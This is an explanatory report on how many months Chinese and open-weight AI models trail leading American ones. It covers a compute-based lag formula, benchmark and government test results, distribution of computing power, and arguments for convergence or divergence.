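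When one leader protects its models, followers may also turn to another leader's. Anthropic says Z.ai gave up trying to copy the cyber skills of Anthropic's Fable model because of the safeguards, then turned to an older Claude model and a competitor's leading model.

Leaders have also become more secretive about their methods. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. Such delays slow the spread of methods, but they don't hide what a released model can do, and they can make it harder to recruit researchers who want to publish.

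## How far behind followers are, and whether the gap widens

Most tests from 2025 and 2026 put the best Chinese and open-weight models three to ten months behind the best American closed ones. The followers have far less computing power than the leaders, so based on compute alone, the lag should be longer. The lag also affects how much a leader gains by holding back a paper for six months. It gains a lot if its followers are six months behind and very little if they are three years behind.

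### A formula for the lag

Suppose that capability depends only on effective compute. The leader's compute grows by a factor *g* each year, algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor *a* for everyone, and the follower always has 1/*r* of the leader's compute. To reach the leader's present level, the follower's effective compute has to grow by a factor of *r*, so

lag = ln *r* / ln(*g* × *a*) years

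With *g* = 5, *a* = 3 and *r* = 10, the lag is ln 10 / ln 15 = 0.85 years, or about 10 months. The table gives the lag in months for other cases.

| Growth per year | Leader has 3 times the compute | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute 5-fold, efficiency 3-fold | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Compute 2.5-fold, efficiency 3-fold | 7 | 14 | 27 |
| Compute 5-fold, efficiency 10-fold | 3 | 7 | 14 |

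A follower's lag stays the same as long as the ratio of the leader's spending to its own does, even as the difference in dollars grows. Suppose the leader's training run costs $1 billion, the follower's costs $100 million, and both costs grow 3.5-fold a year. After three years, the runs cost $43 billion and $4.3 billion. The difference in spending has grown from $0.9 billion to almost $39 billion, but the follower is still 10 months behind.

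Slower growth at the frontier lengthens the lag in months, because the leader takes longer to multiply its effective compute by *r*. The second row of the table may be too optimistic. Whitfill and colleagues assume that efficiency gains come from experiments, so slower compute growth slows those gains in proportion. On that assumption, a drop from fivefold to 2.5-fold compute growth would stretch the 10-month lag to 18 months.

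A follower whose compute grows by a smaller factor *h* each year falls ever further behind. After *t* years,

lag = (ln *r* + *t* × ln(*g*/*h*)) / ln(*g* × *a*)

If the leader grows fivefold and the follower 2.5-fold, the follower loses another three months every year. A follower that starts 10 months behind would be more than 22 months behind after four years.

The formula leaves out several factors. Leaders keep some improvements secret, while followers can learn from the leaders' papers and train on their models' outputs. Developers with equal compute can also differ in skill. The formula also ignores training time. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that a follower that instantly understood a new model would still need perhaps three months for its own training run, while the leader kept advancing.

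### What the tests find

Most groups measure the lag by finding when a leading model first matched the follower's current score. Epoch AI does this with its capabilities index, while *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, does it separately for 17 tests. For each test, the post measures the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open-weight model doing so. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several of these scores in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 passed them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

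Two governments run their own tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models in five fields (CAISI, 2026) and later assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (CAISI, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute tests cyber skills, because defenders can use the lag to judge how long they have before anyone can download a model as capable as today's best (UK AISI, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). Lyptus Research has also measured cyber skills, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds a test of visual reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly.

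| Source | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese against American models, average since 2023 | 7 (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight against closed, January to May 2026 | 4 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Open-weight against closed, nine public tests | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Open-weight against closed, eight private tests | 8 to 10 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 |
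| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 overall, 4 in cyber skills |
| UK AISI | Open-weight models in cyber skills, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 |
| The Decoder | Open-weight models in cyber skills, 2026 | 5.7 |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly, September 2026 | 7 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 in cyber skills, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

American developers have made every model at the top of Epoch AI's index since 2023. The open-weight and Chinese groups now largely overlap, though Alibaba keeps some of its strongest models closed.

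These figures show no clear trend. On the general index, open-weight models trailed by an average of three months in October 2025, according to Epoch AI, and four months in early 2026. UK AISI's range for cyber skills fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months. *How far behind are open models* instead found that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when R1 came out, and has grown since. Changes of a month or two are probably within the margin of error of all these methods.

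Estimates of how far behind a model is can differ even within a single index. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026. GPT-5 had scored slightly less (150.0) in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro slightly more (153.5) in November. This puts K2.6 between five and eight months behind. That range doesn't account for the uncertainty in K2.6's own score, which runs from 148 to 159.

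### Why tests can understate the lag

DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind on CAISI's tests and only about two months behind on the tests in DeepSeek's own report. (DeepSeek did not claim that much. Its technical paper concedes a lag of three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, in CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.)

CAISI committed to its list of tests before seeing the results, and two of the tests use private tasks. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, and can tune a model to do well on a well-known test. That probably explains much of the difference between public and private tests in the LessWrong analysis. The same analysis speculates that the lag on real work is even longer, because developers train on the kinds of tasks that tests contain and the big closed developers get more feedback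 from business customers.

Many reports express the gap as a percentage, which makes it look smaller. The difference between scores shrinks as they approach 100%, even if followers remain just as many months behind. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96% on one mathematics competition and GPT-5.5 scored 99%, but on PortBench, an unpublished programming test, they scored 44% and 78%. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that put the gap at about 3% in October, down from 15% earlier in the year. In the same article, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University puts the lag at two to three months.

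CAISI gets around this by treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task a difficulty δ, and

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

Easy tasks that every model solves do little to show which model is better. On a scale that accounts for this, a 200-point lead roughly triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds on a typical task were more than ten times as high.

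The measured gap depends as much on the choice of skill as on the scale. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 found software vulnerabilities slightly more reliably than Anthropic's Mythos 5 (84.5% against 83.8%). It was much worse at turning vulnerabilities into working attacks (54.4% against 78.0%), according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

Kimi K3 had a similar reception in July 2026. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that it had "all but erased" the American lead, after it beat the leading American models at building web pages and other user interfaces. Five days later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, while the best American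 models reached step 28.5. On a separate set of 41 tasks, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, while the best models achieved it on 20 on average. Both reports can be right, because they tested very different skills. Followers seem to be furthest behind on long autonomous tasks. UK AISI also found that GLM-5.2 lagged by nearly seven months on simulated attacks and four months on short tasks, though it had fewer simulations to go on.

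Measuring the lag from release dates also understates the leaders' advantage. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 but didn't release it until April 2025, so measuring from the release date leaves out four months. If leaders keep their best models internal for longer, the measured lag will shrink without followers getting any closer.

### Why tests can overstate it

Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, where faulty installations can make the models perform worse. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models it tested and thinks it slightly underestimated them. In the Kimi K3 assessment, the American models ran with their safeguards off, so they were more capable than the versions the public can use.

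The first model to pass a given score has often been a little lucky, and closed models have more chances to be lucky because most tests include more of them than open models. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI had access that other developers lacked, which may have inflated the closed models' scores.

All these measurements give the age of the leading model that a follower can match now, but a follower usually wants to know how long it will take to match today's best model. The two figures are the same only if the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's stays constant. For the follower whose compute grows half as fast as the leader's, the first figure starts at 10 months and the second at 14. A widening gap would therefore show up late in the measurements.

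### Who has the computing power

By Epoch AI's median estimates, five American developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The last column estimates how far each of the others trails OpenAI, using the lag formula with fivefold growth in compute and threefold growth in efficiency.

| Developer | H100-equivalents (90% range) | Lag behind OpenAI from compute alone |
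|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | less than a month |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | 2 months |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | 2 to 3 months |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | 5 months |

The differences among the top five are small enough for good methods, or simply the timing of a release, to outweigh them. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 came out within a month of one another in early 2026, and their scores on Epoch AI's index were within 1.4 points. (These totals include the chips that answer users' requests, so they are only a rough guide to research compute.)

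Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the time, so the five developers used somewhat under 40% of the total. The rest served cloud customers, smaller developers of language models, recommendation systems, and fields such as image generation, biology and robotics. A follower can in principle rent some of this remaining compute.

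Outside the top five, the differences are much larger. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites a White House report that the United States has 74% of the world's compute. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined American and Chinese share of the compute used for frontier systems at about 90%.

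### Why followers are closer than their compute implies

OpenAI spent 23 times as much on research compute in 2024 as Z.ai did in the year to June 2025. With *r* = 23, the formula gives a lag of 14 months, but CAISI found GLM-5.2 only six months behind. A six-month lag corresponds to about a fourfold difference in effective compute, so Z.ai seems to have got roughly six times as much effective compute per dollar as the formula assumes. This comparison is rough because the spending figures are a year older than the model.

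Individual training runs show the same pattern. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its speculative estimate for GPT-5 is more than 11 times higher. K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5's score less than six months after GPT-5 came out. If efficiency triples each year, gains over that time would explain a factor of 1.7 of the difference in compute, leaving a factor of six or seven unexplained.

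Epoch AI considers three ways a follower might make up such a difference. The first is to invent better methods faster than the leaders do, but the leaders have more compute for experiments and pay more. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The second is to copy the leaders' methods, which can be quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months. But leaders can also copy followers, and more easily when the followers publish their methods. The third is distillation, which helps followers far more than leaders. Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold difference in compute by a factor of several without closing it. That reduction is about the size of the unexplained factor, but Epoch AI calls the evidence patchy.

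Others give the followers more credit. Brendan Burke, an analyst at Futurum Group, told Osmonbekov that Chinese developers had cut the computing resources needed for attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others, by an order of magnitude because export controls had left them short of chips. The simplest explanation for Z.ai's results, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), is skill, since the company has worked on this line of models longer than almost anyone. These explanations don't rule out distillation, but they affect how well a leader can hold followers back, because followers keep their experience even if the leader blocks their accounts.

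### The case for convergence

Diminishing returns are the main reason to expect followers to catch up. When Gundlach and colleagues compared a developer that always spends $1,000 with a leader whose spending grows 3.6-fold a year, the gap in loss first widened and then closed. The first $1,000 buys about 10²⁰ FLOP, and both developers' losses follow

L = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

where *C* is effective compute. The gap peaks at about 0.20 and is down to 0.09 after ten years.

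By the lag formula, the gap between the same two developers widens. The small one falls nearly six months further behind each year, and after ten years it is almost five years behind. This is consistent with a narrowing gap in loss, because by then the leader's five years of extra progress reduce its loss only slightly. Whether the small developer has caught up depends on how much that small reduction matters.

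Gundlach and colleagues offer one way to judge this. They calculate how much text an ideal observer would have to see to tell which of two models predicts it better, with a 5% chance of error:

tokens needed = 2.65 / difference in loss

The number of tokens the observer needs rises slowly as the models converge, from 13 at the peak of the gap to about 30, or roughly two sentences, after ten years. People would need much more text, but a gap of 0.09 is still far from negligible. The leader's advantage also lasts longer on tasks that require several correct steps in a row, as Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge.

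The argument is stronger for people who use models than for developers who train them. The price of running a model of a given quality has fallen at least ninefold a year, so a user with a fixed budget can run a model nine times larger each year. At the Chinchilla ratio, such a model takes 81 times as much compute to train. The leader's effective compute grows only 14-fold a year, so the user can soon afford the best model, provided someone else has trained it and will sell access.

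The data partly support this. Gundlach and colleagues found that models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had quickly approached the best scores on MMLU-Pro. When they grouped models by number of parameters instead, the gap stayed the same or grew. Since MMLU-Pro has a maximum score, some convergence on it is inevitable. Epoch AI provided better evidence in 2025, finding that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

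For many jobs, a model from a year ago is good enough. The measurement company Larridin told Osmonbekov that Chinese models handle about 75% of the engineering tasks it tracks "reasonably well", at a fifth of the cost of American ones. The American models were still better on the most complex tasks.

The weakest assumption in Gundlach and colleagues' argument is that models learn to predict a fixed body of human text. They are unsure whether their conclusion holds for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which let a model learn skills that are not in the text. This uncertainty affects a large part of current training, because developers now put much of their training compute into reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues also make an exception for direct contests.

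### The case for divergence

The opposite argument is that the leaders' advantages compound. More compute leads to better models, which bring in more revenue and help with research. The added revenue and research help then make the next model better. In the formula, *r* would keep growing.

So far, the measured lags don't show the gap widening quickly. Between May 2025 and January 2026, the Chinese open-weight models in Epoch AI's data all took between 4.0 and 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Given this nearly flat compute and fivefold growth at the frontier, the formula implies that they would fall behind by about five months a year. Yet their best score rose by six points over those eight months, almost as much as the frontier's.

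One reason may be that training compute for the leaders' best models did not grow fivefold a year either. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used only about three times as much as the original GPT-4, released more than two years earlier. The fivefold trend describes the largest runs, which have not always produced the best models. Experiments and reinforcement learning probably mattered more in this period, and outsiders know much less about how those have grown.

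Export controls may have a larger effect in the next few years. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, because American companies were building much larger data centres while Chinese ones struggled to get chips. It quotes Tang Jie of Z.ai as saying the gap may be "actually widening". In November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a lag of up to nine months, citing export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. A nine-month lag would still be within the range of past measurements.

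AI-assisted research could widen the gap even if the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's stayed fixed. If AI raised the leader's efficiency gains from threefold to sixfold a year while the follower's stayed at threefold, the follower would fall about two and a half months further behind each year. Epoch AI expects AI to have a large effect on research within a few years.

Fewer companies may also be able to buy compute on the largest scale. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share is 20% and their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, Epoch AI calculates that they would have 40% within two and a half years and 80% within five. GPU rental prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI considers demand from these two companies the most likely cause. SpaceXAI built Colossus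 1 to train its own models, but agreed to rent the whole site and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year.

This concentration can't continue indefinitely. Once the leaders use most of the world's AI compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the total. For it to keep growing fourfold a year after that, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from about $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI had already begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Otherwise the leaders' compute grows more slowly, and a follower that keeps its share of the world's chips stops falling further behind, though each tenfold increase it still needs takes longer.

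A follower without such a share has no comparable relief. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that only a handful of states can train frontier models at the leaders' pace. They advise the others to get guaranteed access to foreign models, run open-weight ones on their own hardware and pool resources with their neighbours.
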